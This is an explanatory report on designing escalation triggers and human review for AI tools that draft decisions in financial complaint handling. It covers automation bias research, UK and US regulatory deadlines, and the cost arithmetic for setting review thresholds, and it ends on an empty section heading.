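# Escalation and human review for AI tools that draft decisions

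## How a drafting tool works and where people enter

Many organisations now use AI to prepare decisions about people, such as whether to refund a customer, pay an insurance claim or grant a benefit. A drafting tool is an AI system that summarises a case, recommends an outcome or writes a draft, but cannot put any of it into effect. That power belongs to the analyst, who routinely reviews the tool's output and approves, edits or rejects it. Some cases should be escalated, meaning taken out of routine review and sent to a specialist, such as a legal, compliance or vulnerable-customer team. (A vulnerable customer is someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm if a firm does not take care.) A trigger is a stated condition, such as a threat to sue, that causes any case meeting it to be escalated.

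The designers of such a system have to choose triggers that fire on the right cases. They also have to find out whether the analysts who approve the other cases notice when the tool is wrong.

Complaint handling in financial services is a good place to study both problems because firms there already use AI tools to help handle complaints. Yorkshire Building Society, a British mortgage and savings lender, uses three tools under human oversight, according to ITPro's *Yorkshire Building Society touts customer service gains with AI agents*. "Sam" summarises long complaints, "Alf" searches policies and past cases, and "Penelope" drafts the final response. The lender estimates that Sam saves seven minutes per use and Penelope up to 26 minutes on complex complaints. NatWest Group has deployed models that help categorise retail complaints and draft customer letters.

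### One letter, from intake to release

In an invented example, a bank's complaints desk receives 1,000 letters a week. Twenty of them contain a real legal claim that the bank's lawyers ought to handle. One of the 20 comes from a customer who wants £340 of overdraft charges back. On her second page she mentions that her husband died in March, that a branch employee then promised by phone to stop the charges, and that her solicitor is preparing a court claim.

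At intake, software registers the widow's letter, opens a case and puts it in the queue for "charges". Public bodies automate this step too, and some limit what the software can decide. The ICO's *ICE 360 Case Creation Automation*, a record from the UK's data protection regulator, describes software that creates cases but decides neither their outcome nor their priority. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman goes a little further and uses AI to help staff categorise and triage complaints, though not to make decisions. Even so, triage determines who opens a letter and what they expect to find in it. In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, Harris (2026), chief operating officer of the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK consumers and financial firms, warns that rigid systems might filter out complex cases or miss signs of vulnerability.

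**Retrieval.** The tool next searches the bank's records for material relevant to the letter, such as account history, call notes, product terms, policies, and similar past complaints. In a common design, search software scores each document by its similarity to the letter and passes the best matches to a language model, an AI system that produces text in response to text. The model doesn't receive the other documents. Here the note of the phone call is filed under the late husband's customer record, and the search misses it. The analyst will see a list of the retrieved documents, but nothing on it will show that the note is missing.

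**Summary.** The model condenses the letter and the file into a paragraph saying that the customer disputes £340 of charges and asks for a refund. It omits the death, the promise and the solicitor. This is a plausible failure for a model with a narrow task. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise report, and predicts in its literature review that a person who trusts the output is unlikely to recover the missing item. People are also increasingly tempted to rely on summaries because complaints are getting longer. Harris reports that some professional representatives have used AI to answer a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages.

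**Recommendation.** The tool proposes rejecting the complaint because the charges follow the account's terms, and it cites the relevant clause. This conclusion follows from the documents the search retrieved, but it is wrong for this case.

**Draft reply.** The model writes a courteous, complete letter in the bank's house style, explaining why the charges stand.

**Review.** The analyst opens a screen that shows a category, a list of documents, a summary, a verdict and a finished letter. These items agree with one another, but that is weak evidence that they are correct, because the tool built each one partly from the ones before it. The analyst can open the original letter with one click, but whether they do depends partly on how much time they have. Firms buy these tools to save time. NatWest Group says it has saved more than 70,000 hours in its retail business through automated call summaries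 and simpler complaint responses. Those hours include time spent typing and, presumably, some time spent reading.

**Release.** Once the analyst approves, the bank sends the letter and closes the case. Anyone who later wants to reconstruct the decision will depend on the records the bank keeps at this point. GovInsider's *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* recommends preserving the source material and the AI's unedited draft, and making the reviewer's corrections visible. A log entry that records only that AI was used doesn't show which wording came from the AI and which from the analyst.

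### Drafting and acting

An AI agent with the right permissions could run the same steps and then send the letter, refuse the refund and close the complaint itself. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) distinguishes drafting tools from agents by what happens after the text is written. With a drafting tool, a person decides what to do with the output. An agent is connected to other software and has permission to use it, so it can update a customer record or start a payment. Mills notes that firms use the word "agent" loosely, so the label is not a reliable guide to what a tool can do. Yorkshire Building Society calls Sam, Alf and Penelope agents, but the work ITPro describes is summarising, searching and drafting.

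*AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) sets out a scale of AI autonomy with five levels, each named for the role left to the person. Sheldon Mills led the review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. The review appeared in July and sets no rules, but makes seven recommendations for the FCA's Board to consider.

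| Level | Person's role | Division of work | An example Mills gives from inside a firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person uses AI as a tool | An adviser has AI summarise client notes or draft a letter |
| 2 | Collaborator | Person and AI work together | An investigator and AI build a money-laundering case file |
| 3 | Consultant | AI recommends, the person decides | AI recommends business loans; underwriters guide unusual cases |
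| 4 | Approver | AI prepares, the person authorises | AI investigates suspicious activity and drafts the official report; an analyst approves filing |
| 5 | Observer | AI acts within limits, the person monitors | AI resolves customer service requests from start to finish |

Mills took the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A developer can require a highly capable system to consult its user before every action. A complaints tool therefore moves up the scale through a change in its permissions, not through a better language model alone.

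A tool that only summarises on request belongs at level 1. The invented bank's tool does more, and the same software can fit level 3 or level 4, depending partly on how analysts routinely use it. The work fits level 3 if the analyst reads the letter and treats the recommendation as one opinion, but it looks like the suspicious-activity example at level 4 if the analyst reads the finished draft and authorises it.

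That boundary matters legally in the UK, where the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm's business. According to the law firm TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, Mills thinks the regime can cope when people act as operators, collaborators or consultants, but accountability could come under pressure when they act as approvers or observers. Feng and colleagues also ask how designers can keep approvers engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping". They consider level 4 ideal for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions, which describes a disputed £5 fee better than the case of a bereaved customer with a solicitor.

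### Routine review and escalation

The bank has two human checks, which catch different things. Routine review is meant to catch faults in the tool's work, such as a wrong fact, a misread policy, an unfair outcome or a badly worded letter. To catch them, the analyst needs the file, enough time and a willingness to disagree with the draft.

Escalation is for cases that the analyst should not settle. Even a fully accurate draft can be the wrong thing to send, because a customer with a court claim may use it as evidence, or because a customer in crisis needs a phone call first. Editing the draft does not solve these problems, so someone with different authority or training has to take the case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar layered design, in which people monitor ordinary cases and individually approve those above a set value or involving vulnerable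 people. It also warns that case-by-case approval becomes rubber-stamping when volume is high, which is a reason to keep the specialists' queue short.

The two checks are less independent than they look on a process chart. If a trigger fails to fire on the widow's letter, the analyst could still notice the mention of a solicitor. But the analyst knows that the system normally flags legal threats, and may take the missing flag as a sign that there is nothing to find. Where the trigger is placed matters for the same reason. If the summary leaves out the word "solicitor", software that scans only the summary will miss it, but a scan of the original letter at intake can still catch it.

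### Automation bias, from cockpits to language models

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking for oneself. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues investigated it in a 1998 study of airline cockpits, where computers had begun to detect faults and recommend actions. They described pilots using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces two kinds of mistake. People make a commission error when they act on a system's wrong advice, as when the analyst approves the rejection of the widow's complaint. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not point it out, as when the analyst never learns of the solicitor.

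In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka measured how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to 100 events. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The aid stayed silent on six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the other instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

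The aided group nevertheless did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aid helped on the 88 events where it worked and hurt on the 12 where it failed. Subtracting the ordinary events from Skitka's totals leaves about 5.6 correct responses out of 12 with the aid and 11.8 without. An organisation that measures only average accuracy would see the improvement and miss the drop on those 12 events. The students put the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was 94%, so exaggerated faith in the machine does not explain the result either.

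These students were using a simulator and could check their evidence, a gauge, at a glance. An analyst has to read pages of text to make the equivalent check, which probably makes skipping it more tempting. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental literature and found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. A complaints desk with a backlog fits that description fairly well. By 2022 researchers had turned to AI advice, and Passi and Vorvoreanu reviewed about 60 studies of overreliance on AI (cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, 2026). Researchers now apply the same terms to AI agents themselves. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) uses "commission error" to mean that an agent gives up a correct answer because one of its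 software tools returned a wrong one.

Language models add a complication because their advice is prose that can be incomplete. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal drafting, points out that a reviewer can check a false statement against the record but has nothing on the page to check when a fact is missing. It concludes that only redoing the work will reveal the gap. That is too strong for a two-page complaint, where reading the original letter is enough to find the mention of the solicitor, but about right for the phone note that the search never retrieved. Even visible mistakes are hard to catch. In a study that *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites, physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors.

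### Counting what a trigger catches

Four measures describe how well a trigger works, and each is a share of a different group of letters. The base rate is the share of all letters that have the feature the trigger looks for. At the invented desk, 20 letters in 1,000 carry a legal claim, so the base rate is 2%. Recall is the share of those 20 that the trigger catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of the other 980 that it flags. Precision is the share of letters flagged and sent to the specialist that actually carry a claim.

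People easily confuse the last two. A false-alarm rate of 5% means that the trigger wrongly flags 5% of the 980 ordinary letters. Those 49 mistakes can outnumber the real claims, so it doesn't follow that 95% of the flagged letters are genuine. A manager who hears that a trigger is "95% accurate" should ask which group of letters the figure describes.

The measures work because the trigger gives a yes-or-no result for every letter in a known set. Draft replies can't be scored this way because they aren't selected from a known set. *From Process to Evidence* makes this point about generated documents in general, arguing that reviewers can count how many relevant files a search found, but that a judgment about one piece of writing does not carry over to the next. The bank can therefore score its trigger by having someone read a week's letters and count. To learn whether its analysts catch bad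 drafts, it has to give them drafts with known faults and see which ones they approve.

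## What the rules say must reach a specialist

Someone has to decide what a trigger should look for before the bank can count what it catches. Rulebooks and court rules are a good starting point because they attach duties and deadlines to particular things that customers write. Few of them name the person who must handle the case. The usual reason to involve a specialist is that an analyst approving an ordinary reply could breach one of these duties without noticing.

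### Complaints

UK financial firms handle complaints under DISP, part of the FCA's rulebook. The rulebook's glossary defines a complaint as "any oral or written expression of dissatisfaction, whether justified or not" about a financial service. The person must also allege actual or possible financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. A customer doesn't have to use the word "complaint", put anything in writing or be right, and a relative can complain on their behalf. For example, "I've rung four times about this payment and had to borrow the rent from my sister" counts as a complaint.

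The DISP definition of a complaint is deliberately broad, according to Temple and Airey (2025) in *A Practical Guide to Financial Ombudsman Service Claims*, but it has limits. Mondaq's *When is a complaint a complaint under DISP* discusses a case in which the Court of Appeal agreed that a Lloyds customer, Mr Davis, had made no DISP complaint about an interest-rate swap from 2005. Firms shouldn't take much comfort from that case, because treating a grumble as a complaint takes some staff time, while missing a real complaint deprives the customer of a deadline and a clear route to the ombudsman. The trigger for escalation should therefore be broad, especially in a general inbox, where a drafting tool would otherwise answer the message as an enquiry. Complaints should go to the complaints team, including those that customers write with AI, which Hearn (2026), in *AI and complaints*, advises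 accountancy firms to treat like any other.

The FCA's *DISP 1.6 Complaints time limit rules* require a firm to acknowledge a complaint promptly in writing and, since 1 June 2026, to explain in the acknowledgement when a response will come. Within eight weeks of receiving the complaint, the firm must send either a final response or a letter explaining why it can't yet do so and telling the customer that they may go to the ombudsman. Complaints about payment services or electronic money have a shorter limit of 15 business days, extended to 35 only in exceptional circumstances beyond the firm's control. If software files a disputed card payment under "charges" and assigns it eight weeks, the firm can miss the shorter deadline while its dashboard still shows time left.

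In a final response, the firm can accept the complaint, offer redress without accepting it, or reject it with reasons. The letter must also enclose the ombudsman's leaflet, give the ombudsman's web address, tell the customer that they may now refer the complaint, and indicate whether the firm will waive the time limits for doing so. A drafting tool can produce a warm, sensible reply that leaves some of this out. The customer then misses information they are entitled to, and the firm may later find that the six months the customer normally has to approach the ombudsman never started.

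There is also a faster route. Under the FCA's *DISP 1.5 Complaints resolved by close of the third business day*, the usual time limits do not apply if the firm resolves the complaint within three business days of the day it arrives. "Resolved" means that the customer has indicated that they accept the firm's answer, so a system that marks a complaint resolved when the letter is sent will misclassify every complaint where the customer hasn't replied. Even on this route, the firm must send a short written notice that mentions the ombudsman. It must also keep a record of the complaint and of what it did about it, for three years in most cases, under the FCA's *DISP 1.9 Complaints record rule*.

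### Legal threats

In a letter before claim, someone who intends to sue first sets out their case. A practice direction published by the Ministry of Justice governs these letters in England and Wales where no more specific protocol applies. The claimant should give the basis of the claim, the facts, what they want and, if they want money, how they worked out the sum. The defendant should reply within 14 days in a straightforward case and within three months in a very complex one. The reply should say whether the defendant accepts the claim and, if not, which facts and parts of the claim it disputes and why. A defendant that ignores these requirements risks paying extra costs and, if it loses, interest at up to 10% above base rate. The direction was still in force in April 2026, although the Civil Justice Council had proposed a new general protocol before its *Review of Pre-Action Protocols*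 (2025).

The widow's letter in the invented example only reports that her solicitor is preparing a letter before claim, so no 14-day period has begun. But a duty to preserve evidence can start earlier. Bristows' *Legal holds and document preservation*, a law firm's guide to the disclosure rules in Practice Direction 57AD, explains that the duty begins when a party knows that it may become a party to proceedings. The party must suspend routine deletion, notify employees and former employees who may hold relevant documents, and take reasonable steps to stop outside suppliers from destroying theirs. For larger claims in other courts, the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 31B* requires lawyers to tell their clients to preserve documents as soon as litigation is contemplated. The bank's lawyers can't do this in response to the widow's letter unless it reaches them.

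A £340 dispute would normally go to the small claims track, outside both of these directions. The legal team should still see it, because an employee who promised to stop one bereaved customer's charges may have made the same promise to others, and call recordings can't be recovered once the bank's systems delete them. Bristows cites *Earles v Barclays Bank*, a 2009 case in which the court penalised Barclays in costs for failing to search its electronic and email archives properly. Practice Direction 31B also warns that simple keyword searches can miss important documents, and such a search could miss the misfiled note of the widow's phone call.

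The drafting tool also creates evidence. English court rules define a document as anything in which information of any description is recorded. That is wide enough to include the tool's summary, its list of retrieved files and its unedited draft. *Duty to Preserve Documents*, a notice from the law firm Hansel Henson to its clients, lists interactions with AI platforms among the material to keep. In the widow's case, that material would include the tool's summary, which doesn't mention the promise, and its recommendation to reject her complaint.

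Suppose the tool finds the phone note and drafts a letter saying "We are sorry that our colleague did not stop the charges as promised." The apology is fairly safe because, under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence or breach of statutory duty. The words "as promised" are riskier because they concede a disputed fact. A party that admits something in writing after a letter before claim generally needs the other side's agreement or the court's permission to withdraw the admission. The rules on this changed in October 2023, and *Civil procedure's quiet rule changes* (New Law Journal, 2026) reports a High Court ruling on admissions made before then. A flat denial is also risky if nobody has interviewed the employee. DISP lets the bank refund the £340 without accepting the complaint, which may well be the best answer here, but someone who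 knows what the court claim will allege should make that decision.

In US debt collection, a letter can be unlawful whatever it contains. The eCFR's *Communications in connection with debt collection* sets out the rule, Regulation F, as it stood in July 2026. A debt collector must not contact a consumer about a debt if it knows that an attorney represents the consumer on that debt, and knows or can readily find the attorney's name and address. Exceptions include cases where the attorney consents or doesn't respond within a reasonable time. Separately, if a consumer writes that they refuse to pay or want contact to stop, the collector may send only a few kinds of further message, such as notice that it is ending its efforts or intends to use a specified remedy. The consumer's spouse and the executor of a dead consumer's estate have the same protection. An analyst who corrects every error in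 a prohibited draft still breaks the rule by sending it, so the trigger has to block the reply before anyone starts editing it.

### Regulators and ombudsmen

Software that searches for the word "ombudsman" will treat very different letters alike. One customer writes, "The ombudsman's website told me to contact you first." This customer is only mentioning the ombudsman, and is correct. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *How to settle complaints* explains that the service won't usually consider a complaint until the firm has had a chance to look into it. The letter needs only the normal complaints process.

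Another customer writes, "If you don't refund me by Friday, I'm going to the ombudsman." The threat adds no legal deadline. The customer already has the right to go to the ombudsman if the firm's answer doesn't satisfy them, and the final response must tell them so. The threat is still a reasonable sign that earlier contact went badly, so a senior complaint handler could usefully read the file. Sending every such letter to compliance would fill a specialist queue with letters from customers who are only describing their rights. The main danger in a routine draft is wording that discourages the customer from going to the ombudsman, such as "our decision is final".

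A letter from the ombudsman itself is a referral and should go to whoever manages the firm's ombudsman cases. The firm now has to supply its file and justify a decision it has already made. A language model can easily write a persuasive reason for rejecting the complaint that nobody considered at the time, and the firm should be especially careful not to send one at this stage. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the ombudsman wants the FCA to make clear that, as firms adopt more autonomous decision-making, they should give the ombudsman and the consumer a clear rationale.

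Old templates are a risk here too. TLT's *FOS confirms major overhaul of the complaints process* (2026) lists changes from 1 October 2026 to the rules for dismissing complaints and to the ombudsman's "fair and reasonable" test, as well as a pilot of a new registration stage. Forvis Mazars' *Shaping the future of consumer redress* reports that the consultation had proposed removing "good industry practice" from that test. A tool that retrieves past ombudsman decisions as templates may therefore copy reasoning from before the change.

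Some reporting duties apply whether or not the customer mentions a regulator. Forvis Mazars also describes FCA guidance, which took effect on 1 June 2026, on when firms must report emerging problems to the regulator. Complaints about 15 broken promises from the same branch may together be a reportable problem, but an analyst who clears a queue one letter at a time won't spot it. That is a good reason to send compliance a regular count of complaints by cause, along with the few individual letters that need its attention.

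American securities brokers have more specific duties. FINRA, the industry body that supervises them, requires firms under Rule 4513 to keep records of written customer complaints for at least four years. Under Rule 4530, a firm has 30 calendar days to report a written complaint that alleges theft, misappropriation of funds or securities, or forgery, and must also file quarterly statistics on written complaints generally. A customer who writes "that isn't my signature on the transfer form" has probably started the 30-day period, even without mentioning FINRA. If the tool summarises the letter as a request for a copy of the form, the analyst may answer that request correctly without the firm ever filing the report.

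### Vulnerability

The FCA's 2021 guidance on vulnerable customers (FG21/1) describes four drivers of vulnerability. Health covers illness and disability, including mental illness. Life events include bereavement, job loss and the end of a relationship. Resilience is the ability to absorb a financial or emotional shock, and capability includes literacy, digital skills and confidence with money. The widow explicitly mentions a life event in her letter. Other customers give only indirect signs, such as asking for the third time what "arrears" means.

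FG21/1 works alongside the Consumer Duty, the FCA standard that has required firms since 2023 to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Both apply to AI-drafted letters without any special AI rule. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI, with the Duty and vulnerable customers as one of three main areas. It also reports that supervisors will look more closely at how firms use AI.

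The decision to send a vulnerable customer to a specialist depends on whether the customer's circumstances change what the firm should do. Neither the guidance nor the Duty requires a firm to refer every vulnerable customer, which would hardly be workable because so many people fit at least one driver. An analyst can send a large-print letter to a customer with poor eyesight, but a trained colleague may need to phone before any letter goes out if the customer can't follow the reply, can't afford the outcome or has just lost the person who ran the household's finances.

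Firms can also look for signs of vulnerability outside the letter. In an FCA review covered by FIN's *FCA sets out good practice for consumer understanding outcome*, the better firms assessed vulnerability at key points such as onboarding, renewal and arrears, and used "tell-us-once" systems that carried a customer's needs into later contact. If the bank had recorded the bereavement when the widow first reported it, the trigger could have fired on her account record even if the software misread page two. The FCA has also praised an AI tool that checks call recordings for signs of vulnerability, according to Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*.

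The FCA's *Improving the complaints reporting process* (2025) requires firms to report complaints from customers they have identified as vulnerable, however they learned of the vulnerability, and complaints that arise from a failure to consider or respond to vulnerability. The first reporting period runs from 1 January to 30 June 2027. A trigger log could supply much of the figure for complaints from vulnerable customers, though the FCA also reminds firms to collect only what data protection law allows.

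Risk of suicide and signs of abuse need their own trigger that sends the case to a specialist without queueing. DISP's eight-week limit for complaints has no bearing on how quickly someone at risk needs help. A message such as "I don't see a reason to carry on" should immediately reach someone with crisis training, who can phone the customer and contact the emergency services if there is immediate danger. If there are signs of abuse, the trigger should freeze outgoing post, email and app messages until a specialist has found a safe way to contact the customer. The tool will normally address its draft to the address on file, which on a joint account may be the abuser's home, and a letter confirming a request for a separate account could put the customer in danger.

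### Requests that start a clock

Some requests have a legal deadline even though the customer mentions neither the law nor dissatisfaction. This makes them easy to miss, and a draft can answer the apparent question without meeting the legal duty.

**Data access requests.** Under the UK GDPR, people can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. They can ask any employee, aloud or in writing, without naming the law. The organisation normally has one month to respond and can take two more for complex or numerous requests. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets it pause the deadline while it waits for clarification it reasonably needs. If the widow writes "please send me whatever you have about that phone call", she has made a data access request. The data protection team will search properly, and may find the note a fortnight after the bank has told her that no promise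 exists. The team will also have to work out which parts of the note are about her, since the law doesn't protect the data of the dead.

In the US, Regulation E covers errors in electronic transfers from consumer accounts. A customer can give notice by phone or in writing, generally within 60 days of the statement that first shows the error. A message such as "I don't recognise the $86 transfer on 3 May" is enough if the bank can identify the account. The bank then has 10 business days to investigate, or usually up to 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits the money. The deadline still applies if a draft reply advises the customer to try the shop first, so the case should go to the payment disputes team.

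**Mortgage errors in the US.** Regulation X applies to a written notice that identifies the borrower and the loan and describes an error by the servicer, the company that collects the payments. The servicer must generally acknowledge the notice within five business days and respond within 30, which can sometimes be extended by 15. Some errors, including a wrong payoff figure, have shorter limits. For 60 days after the notice arrives, the servicer must not report a disputed payment to the credit bureaus as overdue. An analyst who approves a helpful explanation of the balance has no reason to think of this reporting restriction, and probably cannot suspend the report.

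In the US, a consumer can dispute a credit-report entry with the credit bureau or, in most cases, directly with the lender that supplied it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act and its regulations generally allow 30 days to investigate, and up to 45 in some circumstances. A customer who writes "this loan on my credit report isn't mine" may also be reporting identity theft, so the dispute team should check for fraud before anyone sends a letter that assumes the customer owes the debt.

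### Triggers that firms add for themselves

Firms also set triggers to escalate cases that no rule singles out. These can be useful, but each one takes specialists' time away from cases with legal deadlines.

Reversibility is probably a better trigger for specialist review than the size of the sum. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* describes firms as likely to allow more automation for routine or easily reversed tasks and to keep stronger controls on high-value or material actions. If the bank gets the widow's case wrong, it can refund £340 next week, but it can't easily undo a closed account or a missed house purchase. A trigger based on value alone would also miss her case because the sum is small.

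Press attention is harder to defend as a reason for escalation. A press officer should know when a customer has contacted a newspaper, and should perhaps read the reply before it goes. But DISP requires firms to assess complaints fairly and consistently, and giving better outcomes to customers who threaten publicity works against that. The press office can receive a copy of the case without influencing the result.

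Repeat contact is more informative. A third letter about the same charge often means that the first two replies missed the point, and giving the tool those replies may lead it to repeat the mistake. A different analyst should read the correspondence from the beginning. Low model confidence is a less reliable signal because it reflects only the material the tool was given. In the widow's case, the retrieved documents all supported rejection, so the tool might have reported high confidence.

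A missing-document trigger would have caught her case, because the retrieved file has no note of the call she mentions. Software could list the calls, letters and attachments that a customer refers to, compare the list with what the search found, and hold the draft if anything is missing. At that stage, the case would only need someone to look for the note, not a lawyer. If no note was found, a person could ask the employee.

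The last addition is a customer's request to speak to a person. Linklaters points out that automation can remove the more nuanced help a person would give, and this matters most for vulnerable customers. Yet only 29% of organisations build escalation routes to human support into their systems, according to a survey reported in Financial Reporter's *Financial services leaders admit AI strategies risk harming vulnerable customers*. In a drafting system, a person has technically already approved every letter, so a customer who asks to speak to someone should get a conversation rather than another letter.

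### When several triggers fire at once

Suppose the widow's letter arrives on Monday 5 October 2026 and includes her request for the phone note. The bank has until 5 November to answer the data request and until 30 November to send a final response to the complaint. On 12 October, her solicitor sends a letter before claim, which calls for a reply by about 26 October. The other two deadlines still apply after the case passes to the lawyers. If each team works alone, the lawyers may deny that anyone made a promise, and the data protection team may then send her the note that records it.

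One named person should therefore be responsible for the whole case, with the specialists advising. Safety comes first, then any ban on contact and the preservation of evidence, then the earliest deadline. Because the rules change often, someone should also maintain the list of triggers and record when they last checked each one. In the table below, "US" marks the American rules, the other legal deadlines are British, and the example wording is invented.

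| Trigger | Example wording | Deadline | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of suicide | "I don't see a reason to carry on" | Immediately | Crisis-trained specialist |
| Signs of abuse | "He opens my post" | Immediately; freeze outgoing messages | Vulnerable-customer team |
| Other vulnerability | "My husband died in March" | None fixed; before the substantive reply | Trained analyst or vulnerable-customer team |
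| Complaint | "Nobody rang back and I've paid twice" | 8 weeks; 15 business days for payments and e-money | Complaints team |
| Possible court claim | "My solicitor is preparing a claim" | Preserve evidence at once | Legal |
| Letter before claim | "We will issue proceedings unless you pay" | 14 days; up to 3 months if very complex | Legal |
| Consumer has an attorney (US debt collection) | "Ms Ortiz is my attorney for this debt" | Before any further contact | Legal |
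| Written request to stop contact (US debt collection) | "Stop writing to me about this" | Before any further contact | Compliance |
| Mention of the ombudsman | "Their website told me to write to you" | Existing complaint deadline | Complaints team |
| Threat to go to the ombudsman | "Refund me by Friday or I'll go to them" | Existing complaint deadline | Senior complaint handler |
| Referral by the ombudsman | "Please send us your file on this complaint" | Date in the request | Ombudsman case team |
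| Alleged theft or forgery by a broker (US) | "That isn't my signature" | Report to FINRA within 30 calendar days | Compliance |
| Data access request | "Send me what you have about that call" | One month; up to two more if complex | Data protection team |
| Payment error (US) | "I don't recognise this transfer" | 10 business days; usually up to 45 days with provisional credit | Payment disputes team |
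| Mortgage error (US) | "You haven't credited my June payment" | Acknowledge in 5 business days; respond in 30 | Mortgage error team |
| Credit-report dispute (US) | "This loan isn't mine" | 30 days; sometimes 45 | Credit disputes team, with a fraud check |
| Large or irreversible action | "Close the account and send the balance" | Firm's choice; before release | Senior approver |
| Press attention | "I've emailed the newspaper" | Firm's choice; before release | Press office, for information |
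| Repeat contact | "This is my third letter" | Any deadline already running | A different analyst |
| Low model confidence | None; the tool reports it | Firm's choice; before approval | Experienced analyst |
| Missing document | "As your colleague told me by phone" | Before approval | Analyst or records team |
| Request for a human | "Can I please speak to someone?" | Firm's choice; ideally the same day | Person able to change the outcome |

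## How to set a trigger: the arithmetic

Every trigger needs a cut-off. A customer who writes "My solicitor thinks this is a disgrace" may be about to sue or may just be angry, so the bank has to decide how likely a court claim must be before a lawyer reads the letter.

### The threshold

Suppose a lawyer's review costs £25, and an ordinary reply to a customer with a real legal claim costs £5,000 on average. (These figures are invented, and the £5,000 should include harm to the customer as well as the bank's own costs.) Let *p* be the probability that a letter contains a claim. The expected loss from keeping the letter in routine review is *p* × £5,000, while sending it to a lawyer costs £25, assuming the lawyer always prevents the loss. Escalation is therefore cheaper when *p* is above £25 / £5,000, which is 0.5%, or one letter in 200.

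This is a version of the reject option, a rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. The rule goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates it as declining when the expected loss from the system's best answer exceeds the loss from declining.

If lawyers catch only 40% of the problems that reach them, escalation costs £25 and still leaves 60% of the expected loss. The saving falls to *p* × £2,000, and the threshold rises to 1.25%. In general, the threshold is the cost of review divided by the product of the catch rate and the loss. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, account for the expert's mistakes in a similar way. Their system compares the expected cost of its own answer with the expected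 cost of the expert's, and defers only when the expert's is lower. A fixed cost of review is a special case of this rule. So even when the tool is uncertain, escalating a letter makes sense only if the specialist is likely to do better.

Franc and colleagues note that the cost-based rule is hard to apply when the two costs come in different units, as when a bank weighs a customer's life against a specialist's time. The bank can instead set a maximum risk for the letters it does not escalate, and escalate as few as that limit allows. Or it can fix the share of letters that specialists can take and minimise the risk in the rest. Franc and colleagues prove that all these versions lead to the same strategy, which is to rank cases by expected loss and escalate those above a cutoff. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies the risk-limit version to AI systems. Experts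 grade a sample of the system's answers by the standards they use for their own work, and the organisation then picks the rule that releases the most answers within its error limit.

### A week at the complaints desk

At the invented desk, a trigger with 95% recall catches 19 of the week's 20 legal claims. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it also flags 49 ordinary letters. The lawyers therefore receive 68 letters, of which 28% are legal claims (the trigger's precision).

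The costs don't justify a stricter trigger, even though nearly three in four of the letters the lawyers review are false alarms. Reviewing the 49 false alarms costs £1,225. Reviewing the 19 real claims saves £95,000 if the lawyers catch every problem, and £38,000 if they catch 40%. Loosening the trigger to flag the twentieth claim would be worthwhile if it added fewer than about 200 false alarms, or about 80 at the lower catch rate.

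Most of the trigger's value comes from the letters it clears. Before screening, each letter has a 2% chance of containing a claim, which is above both thresholds. If lawyers' time were unlimited, having them review all 1,000 letters would be worth the £25,000 cost. After screening, only one of the 932 unflagged letters contains a claim, a probability of about 0.1%, so the bank can reasonably leave those letters with analysts. If the lawyers catch every claim in the letters they review, the week costs £1,700 in reviews and £5,000 for the missed claim.

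The software does not need an exact probability for each letter. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. A letter goes to the lawyers whether its chance of containing a claim is 10% or 60%. Telling 0.2% from 0.8% is the hard part. Only about five in 1,000 letters scored at 0.5% should contain claims, so the bank needs thousands of checked letters to know whether its scores are right near the threshold.

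Each new trigger adds false alarms. If five independent triggers each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that an ordinary letter sets off none of them is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Together they flag the other 23%, roughly 220 of the 980 ordinary letters. Twenty such triggers would flag 64%. To keep the total at 5%, each of the five would need a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Real triggers tend to overlap, because a long angry letter can set off several at once, so the true total is probably lower than 23%. The bank should measure that total directly, because separate reports on the five triggers would each show a rate of 5%, which looks acceptable.

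### When more escalation makes things worse

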